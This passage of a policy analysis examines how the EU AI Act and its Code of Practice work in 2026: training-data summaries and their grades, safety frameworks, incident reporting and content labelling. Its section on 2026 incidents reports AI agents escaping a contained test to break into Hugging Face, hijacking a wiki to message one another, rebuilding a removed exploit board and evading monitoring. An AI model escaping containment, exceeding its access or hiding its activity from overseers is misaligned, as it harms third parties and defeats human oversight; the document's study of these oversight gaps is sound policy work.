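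In the third section of the summary, a provider must describe how it handles opt-outs, which makes that part of its policy public. The rest can stay private, so outsiders can't grade the policies as they have graded the summaries.

### A year without fines

Soon after the duty began, OpenAI released GPT-5 (7 August 2025), Google released Gemini 3 (November) and Mistral released its 3 series (December). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that none of these models came with a summary. The companies instead put a few lines about training data in their usual documentation. OpenAI wrote a single sentence, which mentioned public information from the internet, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers.

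All three companies had signed the Code, and Open Future considered their neglect of the training data summary a breach of their commitments as signatories. That is not quite right, because the summary is a requirement of the Act itself and the Code doesn't cover it. The companies therefore had even less justification for calling it optional.

Open Future suggested that the companies may have been waiting for a competitor to publish first, since they lost nothing by delaying. It also suggested that they may have been reluctant to show that they all train on much the same data, which is everything they can get from the public web. They later published the form without the list of domains that would have shown this, which fits the second explanation, though fear of lawsuits would explain the omission equally well.

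Google and OpenAI told Euractiv in January that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. According to Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, the Commission was willing to impose fines if necessary but was itself still assessing whether the duty applied immediately to newer models.

### The first five summaries

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz had to use search engines, chatbots and a manual search of developers' websites to find five summaries by 12 January. One of the five was doubtful because the file, which Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model, resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a summary under the Act.

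Each document was scored on 242 metrics, most of which check a single piece of information, such as whether the provider gives a contact address. Each metric earns 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and important ones count for more. The results are combined into two grades: transparency, which covers whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and usefulness, which covers whether people can find the document, understand it and act on it.

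| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A (93%) | A+ (97%) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish open project | B+ (88%) | C+ (71%) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ (87%) | A (95%) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | B+ (83%) | B+ (86%) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D (33%) | F (25%) |

Microsoft's document omitted whole sections. Where the template required a yes or no answer on the use of public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

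The researchers graded optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward developers who volunteer more, so a summary could meet the legal minimum and still lose marks. They skipped fields that didn't apply, which helps developers with simple data. Bria AI, for example, earned an A for usefulness because it trains only on licensed material, about which the template requires very little. The graders also didn't see the training data, so a well-written false summary could get a high grade.

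The grades are not neutral either. Mozilla funded the study and employs one of the three researchers, and it had worked with Open Future on the proposal for a stricter template. But the faults they found in Microsoft's file don't depend on how strictly it is graded. The good grades matter more for judging the large developers' excuses. If volunteers in Poland could fill in the form by January, OpenAI and Google could have too, although those companies use more sources and have more lawsuits to worry about.

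### From five to eighty

The count has since risen quickly.

| Date in 2026 | Found | Who counted | Developers new to the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 5 summaries | Blankvoort and colleagues | Hugging Face, Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash, Bria AI, Microsoft |
| July | 11 models from seven providers | Maynard | Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| 7 August | 39 summaries | AI Accountability Lab | Anthropic, Mistral, xAI, MiniMax and others |
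| Early December | 80 summaries | AI Accountability Lab | ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent and others |

Google, Meta and OpenAI had published summaries before the Commission could fine anyone. In July, Maynard still found no summary from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI that used the template, but all three had one by 7 August. MiniMax was then the only Chinese developer with a summary. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent published theirs during the autumn.

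The running count in the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* includes grades for 64 of the 80 summaries. It also lists 46 models that the researchers think need a summary but for which they couldn't find one. These are the results for some of the best-known developers:

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as missing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
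| Anthropic | 8 | C, once C+ | D+ | 6 |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | 2 | C and C+ | C | 0 |
| Microsoft | 8 | C+, once D | C to F | 1 |
| ByteDance | 4 | C | D+, once D | 0 |

Small and open developers still get the top grades. Pleias, a French company that trains on openly licensed text, has an A+ for both transparency and usefulness.

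The large companies lose marks for vague language. In the AI Accountability Lab's examples, Anthropic wrote that "some data" was collected up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content. A rights holder can't tell from Microsoft's wording whether it used the method on the model in question. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material, although the template requires a general description of such measures.

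All 46 models on the missing list come from companies that have signed the whole Code, most likely because the researchers have looked hardest at signatories. The list is therefore not evidence that signatories behave worse than others. Alibaba, Baidu and Moonshot appear on neither list, although the researchers had named all three in August as Chinese developers with recent models and no summary they could find. The true number of missing summaries is most likely higher than 46.

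The number also depends on what counts as a separate model. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, but the researchers could not find one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google sometimes covers a whole model family with one document. The European Commission allows models to share a summary only if the content would be identical and the summary names every model it covers. Luna's summary should therefore name Sol if both models were trained on the same data; otherwise, Sol needs its own summary.

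### Did the threat of fines cause the rise?

The increase is less dramatic than it looks, because different people counted in different ways. Maynard's list for July leaves out Bria AI's summary, which the Dublin researchers had already found in January, so he evidently missed some. The other three counts come from the same group and rise from 5 to 39 to 80.

That group also got better at searching. It found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages more or less by accident, and its website invites readers to send in summaries it has missed. Some documents in the later counts could therefore be older than they seem. But better searching can't be the whole explanation for Google and OpenAI, because both companies indicated in January that they were still working on their summaries.

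Developers also released many new models in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, which couldn't have had summaries before they existed. Looking only at models that were already out avoids this problem. Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3 both went on the market in late 2025 without a summary, and both have one now, so the companies changed their behaviour on existing models.

New releases seem to explain much of the growth since August. On 7 August the researchers had found 39 summaries and listed 20 models without one, so 66% had a summary. In December they had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models without one, or 63%. The number of summaries doubled in the first four months of enforcement, but the share hardly changed. This comparison is rough because the researchers announced in August that they would start counting close relatives like Luna and Sol as separate models, which lengthens the list of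 models without summaries.

The 2027 deadline for older models allowed companies to lawfully publish nothing yet about models from before August 2025, and Maynard thought that most of the absent developers were relying on it. Mistral can't rely on it for its 3 series, which came out in December 2025, and neither can Anthropic for the much newer Fable 5, its flagship at the time of his count. Some companies have published early. Of the 16 summaries still waiting for a grade in December, 12 are Microsoft's, mostly for old models such as Phi-1 and Phi-2 that don't need one until August 2027, so the current threat of fines can't explain those early summaries.

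The other leading developers' summaries fit the deadline. None of those from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI covers a model from before August 2025. If these companies had simply become more open, one might expect them to have summarized at least one older model that people still use. Anthropic's record is harder to explain as simple compliance. It has published summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but the AI Accountability Lab lists six earlier ones, from Opus 4.1 to Sonnet 4.6, as missing theirs. The researchers read the law as requiring those too. Anthropic seems to have summarized the models it was selling as enforcement approached, without going back to earlier ones.

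California's Training Data Transparency Act is another possible cause. Since 1 January 2026 it has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary covering twelve categories. A company that has gathered this information for California can fill in the European form more easily. But the law can't explain the timing, since the leading developers still had no European summaries weeks after it took effect. xAI challenged the Californian law in court, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets, and lost in March. According to Orr, xAI is appealing. Meanwhile, it has published summaries in Europe, where it would otherwise risk a fine.

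Some companies may have published summaries because officials explained in the first year's informal talks what they wanted, rather than from fear of a penalty. These reasons are hard to separate because everyone in those talks knew when the AI Office would gain its enforcement powers.

The threat of enforcement is still the best single explanation for when the leading developers published. The legal duty and the template were the same in December 2025 as in July 2026, but by July a company without a summary could soon be fined. Signing the Code does not explain the timing, since Google, Mistral and OpenAI ignored the duty after signing, while Meta refused to sign but published before Anthropic and Mistral. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) suspected in March that companies were taking advantage of the year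 without enforcement, and the events of the following months fit that suspicion fairly well.

The effect of the Commission's formal requests about copyright is less clear. On 7 August Euractiv ran a story about "half-hearted data disclosures", and later that month it repeated that many developers had provided only sketchy information or none. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent published their training data summaries sometime between early August and December, and several Chinese companies received binding requests in that period. Because the Commission hasn't named the recipients, outsiders can't tell whether the requests came before the summaries or went to the same companies.

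### Documents, but few details

The summaries are a change in documentation, though not necessarily in practice. At least a dozen developers have published a summary that they hadn't published in January, and the law is probably why the largest of them did so.

The summaries have barely improved since fines became possible. GPT-6 Astra has the same grades as GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's usefulness grade has been D+ for every model. Microsoft's usefulness grade rose from D+ to C between two versions of its image model. The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of trying "to box-tick their way out" of the duty. Developers could fairly defend the vague parts by replying that the Commission asked for a narrative summary and chose the wide bands itself, but this doesn't excuse the missing domain list, which the template plainly requires.

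To get the domain list, the AI Office has to tell a company that its summary isn't good enough, and there is no public sign that it has done so. As long as a mediocre summary carries no greater penalty than a thorough one, a developer that fears copyright lawsuits has good reason to publish a mediocre one.

Some companies have probably changed their procedures too, since filling in the form requires keeping track of sources and collection dates. The Swiss AI Initiative told the Dublin researchers that it would take their criticism into account in its next summary. There is no comparable evidence for the large developers, which may already have had good internal records and copied only a small part of them into the form.

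No one has yet shown that a summary changed a developer's decision about what to train on. Bria AI uses only licensed data, but because of its business model, not the template. Comparing the summaries of successive models could provide evidence. Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family, and the AI Accountability Lab has found that these often differ in important ways. If a source disappeared between versions after a rights holder complained, that would suggest the developer had changed its decision. Because the scraped domains are missing from the summaries, such a change would be visible only for the datasets that developers name.

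## Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports under the Code

Developers publish their training-data summaries, but most of what they write about severe risks goes only to the AI Office. The Code's safety and security chapter sets out what signatories promise to do about those risks. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups that wrote it. Signatories commit to much more under this chapter than under the Code's other two, because they promise to hold back a model if they find its risks unacceptable, but each company decides for itself which risks are acceptable.

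### Writing a framework

A signatory starts by writing a safety framework. In it, the company must explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and who is responsible for what. It must also forecast when it will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any it has now.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

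At least once a year after a release, the company checks whether the framework still suits its models and whether staff have followed it. It has to record any departures and the reasons for them. Each new version of the framework comes with a changelog explaining what changed and why, so the AI Office should be able to tell when the company has weakened a commitment.

### Looking for risks

Every signatory must consider four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks from its model, such as those to public health or democracy, and write scenarios showing how each could lead to harm.

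The developer then tests the model. The tests must be state of the art and include open-ended exploration, because a fixed list of tests finds only the dangers somebody has thought of. Testers need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and they must try hard to bring out its full abilities. Otherwise a low score might mean only that the testers gave poor instructions or that the model was hiding what it could do. Under the chapter, 20 business days is considered enough time for most tests.

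The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It can give a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an older model the company already understands well. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, so a smaller, cheaper variant could qualify but a new flagship couldn't. The older model need not have gone through the Code's process if it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 and the company has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

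A company can also go without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early and found none. The chapter gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. The company must then treat the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty when it judges the risk, and explain to the AI Office why they are missing. This exception could matter a good deal because qualified evaluators are scarce.

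### Deciding whether to go ahead

Under Commitment 4, the chapter's strictest rule, a signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it has to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

To make this decision, the company divides each of the four main risks into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company must also add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's abilities and safeguards can fail.

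Suppose a developer measures hacking ability by the share of simulated company networks that a model can break into. In its framework, the developer promises to give only vetted customers access to any model that breaks into 20% or more. Its new model breaks into 17%. With a safety margin of five percentage points, the developer has to treat the result as 22% and restrict access, but with a margin of two points it can treat the result as 19% and sell the model to anyone.

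The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. The developer also chose the 20% limit and the simulated networks. The AI Office can object to any of these choices, but it has no common scale for comparing different companies' limits.

Martino Lena (*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026) argues that developers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but don't have to disclose them as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. She overstates the problem for signatories, which must justify their risk tiers in their frameworks and tell the AI Office how they decided to proceed. Her criticism is fairer when applied to disclosure to the public and to comparisons between companies, since each developer can justify its choices in its own terms.

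A signatory must also protect its models against theft. It has to plan for attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million, and for insiders, which here include the models themselves. This duty doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download.

### The model report

The company gives the AI Office a model report by the day of release. The report must contain a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. It also includes all the test results needed to understand the risks. The Model Documentation Form leaves these results out.

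For each relevant test, the company must supply at least five random samples of what the model received and produced, and the AI Office can ask for more. Because the samples are random, the company can't pick the most reassuring ones. The company also attaches any available reports by outside evaluators and describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, and the company doesn't have to wait for a reply before it releases the model. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office believes it is acting in good faith and has received an interim version with the main justification.

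For example, a developer that notifies the Commission on 1 March 2027 and plans a release on 1 June has to approve its framework by 29 March. If outside evaluators need 20 business days, they should start by 4 May. The model report is due on 1 June. If the Office accepts a delay, the report is due on 22 June, three weeks after customers start using the model.

The company must update the report every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them. It must also update the report when something undermines the argument for safety, such as a serious incident.

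### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to assign responsibility for four tasks: overseeing how it manages severe risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the work is adequate.

A company can meet this commitment by following a structure described in the chapter. A board committee oversees the risks, and the executives in charge of research or products manage them. Another executive outside those areas monitors the risks, and an internal audit function or its equivalent checks the whole arrangement. An executive whose success depends on launching models therefore isn't the only one judging whether they are safe.

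The chapter also asks for a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this include staff feeling comfortable raising concerns and the company not retaliating against people who report risks to the authorities.

In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how to interpret these requirements. It concentrates on the four roles, which it finds most need clarification, and turns them into a detailed checklist. This suggests that even 15 months after the Code came out, it wasn't obvious what companies had to do to comply.

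### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines that run from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
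| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company has to report an incident if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, even without proof. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it, while the root cause analysis can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

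The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025. Both the Code and the template state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (on the template, see act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

The Code's five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's own definition of a serious incident doesn't mention. That definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A company that didn't sign the Code could argue that a break-in that caused none of these harms wasn't a serious incident, but a signatory has promised to report any serious breach.

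Signatories must consider near misses when they assess risks, and must include any relevant pattern of near misses in the report on a later incident, but they don't have to report near misses separately.

### Which steps constrain a developer

The commitments differ in how much they ask a company to change.

| Step | Level it aims at | What it requires of the company |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Paper | Write down the limits it will later apply |
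| Risk identification and tests | Procedure | Spend time and staff before a release |
| Acceptance decision | Decision | Hold back or restrict a model with unacceptable risks |
| Safeguards and security | Procedure and decision | Limit what the model will do and who can reach it |
| Model report | Paper | Justify a decision it has already taken |
| Division of responsibility | Procedure | Involve people who don't depend on the launch |
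| Incident reports | Paper and procedure | Investigate, and reassess the risks if necessary |
| Published summaries | Paper | Release shortened frameworks and model reports |

Only the acceptance decision and the safeguards directly limit what a developer may release. The documents can still matter, because a company that must send the AI Office its reasons for a launch may find that those reasons are weak.

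The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove commercially sensitive details.

### How much the frameworks promised

The largest developers had safety frameworks before they signed the Code, mostly because of pledges they made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks for the non-profit SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

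Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. Both have signed the Code. The median was 18%. To find out whether better scores were realistic, the researchers calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the highest mark earned on each criterion. It was 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median company | Best practice of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
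| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance. The researchers suggest one possible explanation: companies can copy governance practices from other industries but may still have to invent ways of analysing AI risks. If so, a company has less excuse for lacking an internal audit than for lacking a reliable estimate of how likely it is to lose control of a model.

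The low scores are on several points that the Code now covers:

| What the Code asks for | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers of risk | Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept |
| Open-ended testing | Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks |
| An executive who monitors risks and doesn't run research or products, in the chapter's suggested structure | The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was 0%, though Anthropic scored 75% |
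| Internal audit or an equivalent, in the same structure | Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% |
| A changelog for each new version | Some promises had become weaker without a clear justification |

In many frameworks, the company also wrote that it "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development. Some frameworks measured risk against competitors' practices, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. The researchers concluded that the frameworks worked better as internal tools for companies than as a way to hold them to account.

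The researchers scored whether a company had made a written commitment, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a careful company that wrote little would score badly. A score of 34% against standards that the nuclear industry took decades to develop also doesn't mean that a company meets 34% of the Code. The researchers published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 individual scores, so anyone can check them.

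The 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise treats the effectiveness of safety frameworks as uncertain. Its chair, Bengio, also helped lead the drafting of the Code. The SaferAI scores are most useful as a baseline, though a higher score would show only that a company had promised more. If the Code works, frameworks should improve most on the points in the table above, and more among signatories than among other developers.

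### What companies say they have changed

Some of the Code's measures were already common practice. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, went through the third draft of the safety chapter measure by measure and collected relevant passages from companies' public documents. The final Code may make those existing practices harder for companies to drop.

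Companies have said little publicly about which of their practices are new. On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its work on safety, security and transparency fits the Code, but practices can fit the Code without having changed because of it. Tom Gordon, who leads OpenAI's policy work in the region that includes Europe, told TNW that the company had "collaborated closely" with the Commission on implementing the Act. Google told TNW that it was dedicated to meeting all applicable rules.

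The European Commission goes somewhat further, describing its informal dialogues with developers as a way "to improve their practices", but it doesn't name a practice that improved. It has seen the confidential documents, so it is better placed than outsiders to judge, but it also has an interest in showing that its preferred method works.

OpenAI's clearest change of procedure was an internal framework for reporting incidents faster, which it published on 16 September 2026. It had promised the framework on 5 September, when it admitted that its agents had taken over a German-language website. The EU's reporting duty may have contributed, but the duty had already applied for 13 months, and OpenAI made the promise only after outside researchers had exposed the incident.

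OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that OpenAI also paused work that summer. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it stopped developing and testing its most advanced models for two weeks and tightened its security and monitoring. Under Commitment 4, a signatory must not carry on developing a model whose risks are unacceptable, so the Code would have required a pause if OpenAI had judged the risks unacceptable. But OpenAI had plenty of reasons to pause without the Code, because its agents had just attacked another company.

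DW reported in July that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the request of the US government. The Code gives the AI Office no comparable opportunity to request a delay, because the Office receives the model report on the day of release. It needs either good informal contacts or its formal powers to intervene earlier.

If the Code did lead a company to hold a model back, outsiders might never hear of it. The company would explain the decision in documents for the AI Office and could tell its customers that the model wasn't ready.

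### The incidents of 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 were the first serious test of the reporting rules. In the best-known one, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol, stole no customer data, according to the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations without permission.

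A Commission official said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about these incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This is a point in favour of the rules, or at least of the year of informal talks, since the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone for not reporting. The official didn't say how quickly the companies had reported, so outsiders can't tell whether they met the five-day deadline.

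OpenAI's record on other incidents is less impressive.

| Incident involving OpenAI's agents | Who first noticed or revealed it | Did OpenAI report it to the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | Yes, before it became public |
| Takeover of a dormant wiki from Graz, Austria | Outside researchers | Yes, according to the Commission, but the date is unknown |
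| Activity on RubyGems, an online registry of software | Outside researchers | Not formally, as of mid-September |

The agents used the wiki for two months to pass messages to one another and wrote about 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. Two days later Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). He wouldn't say when it had arrived.

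The date matters because OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before the company commented publicly. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* attributes this to Reuters. The Code gave OpenAI five days to report the takeover if it was a serious cybersecurity breach, but set no deadline if it wasn't and nobody suffered serious harm. TNW points out that the rules don't clearly cover a model that does something nobody intended but causes no measurable damage.

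Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. This conflicts with Regnier's statement, which both Reuters and the Belgian agency Belga carried, so OpenAI very probably did file a report. It is still unclear whether it did so before or after the researchers went public.

Researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the RubyGems registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

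According to Euractiv, OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly. This is possible because the law doesn't say precisely how serious an incident has to be. If OpenAI's account is right, it probably didn't have to report anything. But the company made that judgement itself, about an incident that outsiders had revealed.

Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they planned. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, so it evidently wasn't satisfied with what they had volunteered. It has not published an assessment of either company's reports.

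Companies can report only what they notice. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes how OpenAI's agents shared exploits on a message board they had built inside the company's systems. Monitoring should have caught this but didn't. Staff discovered it about two months later, after unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage. They removed the board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

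The Code partly addresses this problem. Signatories must search news reports, social media, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models have caused harm, so they can't ignore what outside researchers publish. They are also expected to monitor their models after release. *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that senior Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks. However, a developer that monitors poorly will have fewer incidents to report than one that monitors carefully, so its reports will make it seem safer.

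### Whether the rules reach testing before release

The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released. The Act's research exemption, in Article 2(8), also covers testing and development before a model goes on the market, and The New York Times reported that such testing is largely exempt. Küsters, who works on digital policy at the think tank CEP, concludes that the incident probably didn't have to be reported.

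Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue instead that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement supports their claim that this one was reportable because, as the European Digital SME Alliance stresses, Sol is a released product that people in Europe can use. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in the same month the incident became public, so the exact dates may matter.

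OpenAI's report of the break-in doesn't show that the Act required one, because a company can report voluntarily. Whether the Act requires a report depends on the model and the stage it has reached.

| Situation | What the Act requires | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|
| A company learns that a model in training will cross the compute threshold | It must notify the Commission | An approved framework within four weeks |
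| It tests a model already on the EU market | All duties in Article 55 apply | Deadlines for incident reports |
| It tests a model that it later releases | The test itself is exempt, but the company has to have assessed the risks by the release | Lighter tests during development and a full assessment before release |
| It has an accident with a model that it never releases | Probably nothing | A promise to report serious incidents at every stage of a model's life |

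The exemption can't excuse companies from testing a model before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of their models as well as from their release and use, and under Recital 114, they should evaluate a model particularly before it first goes on the market. The Commission could therefore fine a company for releasing a model without testing it properly, but it would have more trouble fining the company for what went wrong during the test.

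The best argument that the Act covers an escaped model is that the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't extend to testing in the real world. MLex (2026) notes this limit, but adds that it is unclear what happens when a model breaks out of a test that was supposed to be contained. It is hard to call a test a laboratory experiment once the agent is attacking another company's servers.

That argument conflicts with the Act's definition of testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines it as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data and check that the system complies with the Act. An accidental break-in meets none of these conditions. A court might still decide that the legislators meant to exempt only experiments that stay contained, but the Commission would be asking it to stretch the text to uphold a fine.

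On the wording alone, a company that has an accident with a model it never releases most likely has no duty under the Act to report it. If the company instead puts the model on the market later, its risk assessment must take into account what it learned from the accident, but the report could come many months after the accident.

The Code goes further. Signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They promise to stop development if the risks become unacceptable, to run models in isolated environments to prevent the models from copying themselves out, and to protect unreleased weights with encryption and strict access controls. They also promise to track serious incidents and report them "along the entire model lifecycle".

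OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, so they have promised to report a serious breach even if it happens in a test of an unreleased model. Meta has made no such promise. But the Commission can't fine a signatory merely for breaking the Code, so there is no penalty for breaking this promise where the Act doesn't apply. Companies still largely decide what to report and when, which is how *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) described the situation at the end of November.

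Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report accidents that happen during testing. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. He suggests that the Commission could use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate mechanism. Guidance would be the quickest option, but it can't create a duty that the Act lacks. A change to the Code would bind only the companies that accepted it.

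GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, proposes changing reporting laws so that companies must report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, and independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Without such protection, a developer that reports more than the law requires may face extra questions, and possibly a fine, that a competitor would avoid by not noticing its own incidents.

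## Labels and marks on AI-generated content

Outsiders can check the output of a developer's chatbots and image generators more easily than its incident reports, which they can't read. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires much of that output to carry a mark or label, and anyone with an image file and the right software can look for the mark.

### Who owes which duty

Article 50 divides the work between the provider of an AI system and its deployer, meaning a person or organisation that uses the system for anything other than private purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list four duties, all with exceptions for law enforcement:

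| Duty | Who owes it | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI | Provider | It is obvious |
| Put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text | Provider | Help with standard editing, or changes that don't substantially alter the original |
| Tell people that a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits | Deployer | None |
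| Label deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | For text, a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility |

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A realistic AI-generated picture of a real town under water can therefore count even if it shows no people. If the deepfake is part of an evidently satirical or fictional work, the deployer may disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

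The exception for text gives publishers a reason to keep editors involved, because an article that an editor has reviewed needs no label, though readers can't tell how closely the editor read it.

The duties also cover AI agents that interact with people, for instance by making bookings or negotiating contracts. In the Commission's view, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will interact with a person, the provider should design it to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely.

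Private individuals may post deepfakes on social media without labelling them, unless the activity regularly earns them money. A social network that only hosts other people's posts isn't a deployer, so it has no duty under Article 50 to label them. The article applies to systems, not models, so a developer that releases only a model's weights doesn't have to mark anything. But a company that turns those weights into an app does, even if the app is free and open-source.

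Labelling content doesn't make it lawful. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, with fines of up to 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

### Dates and enforcers

The Omnibus extended the deadline for older generative systems to 2 December 2026, but only for machine-readable marks, as AKOS points out. Chatbots still had to identify themselves and deployers had to label deepfakes from August. Companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation by then, though the Commission recommends doing so where feasible, according to the law firm Cobalt.

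The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes who enforces the rules. The AI Office supervises systems such as ChatGPT, whose maker also built the underlying model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those that EU institutions use.

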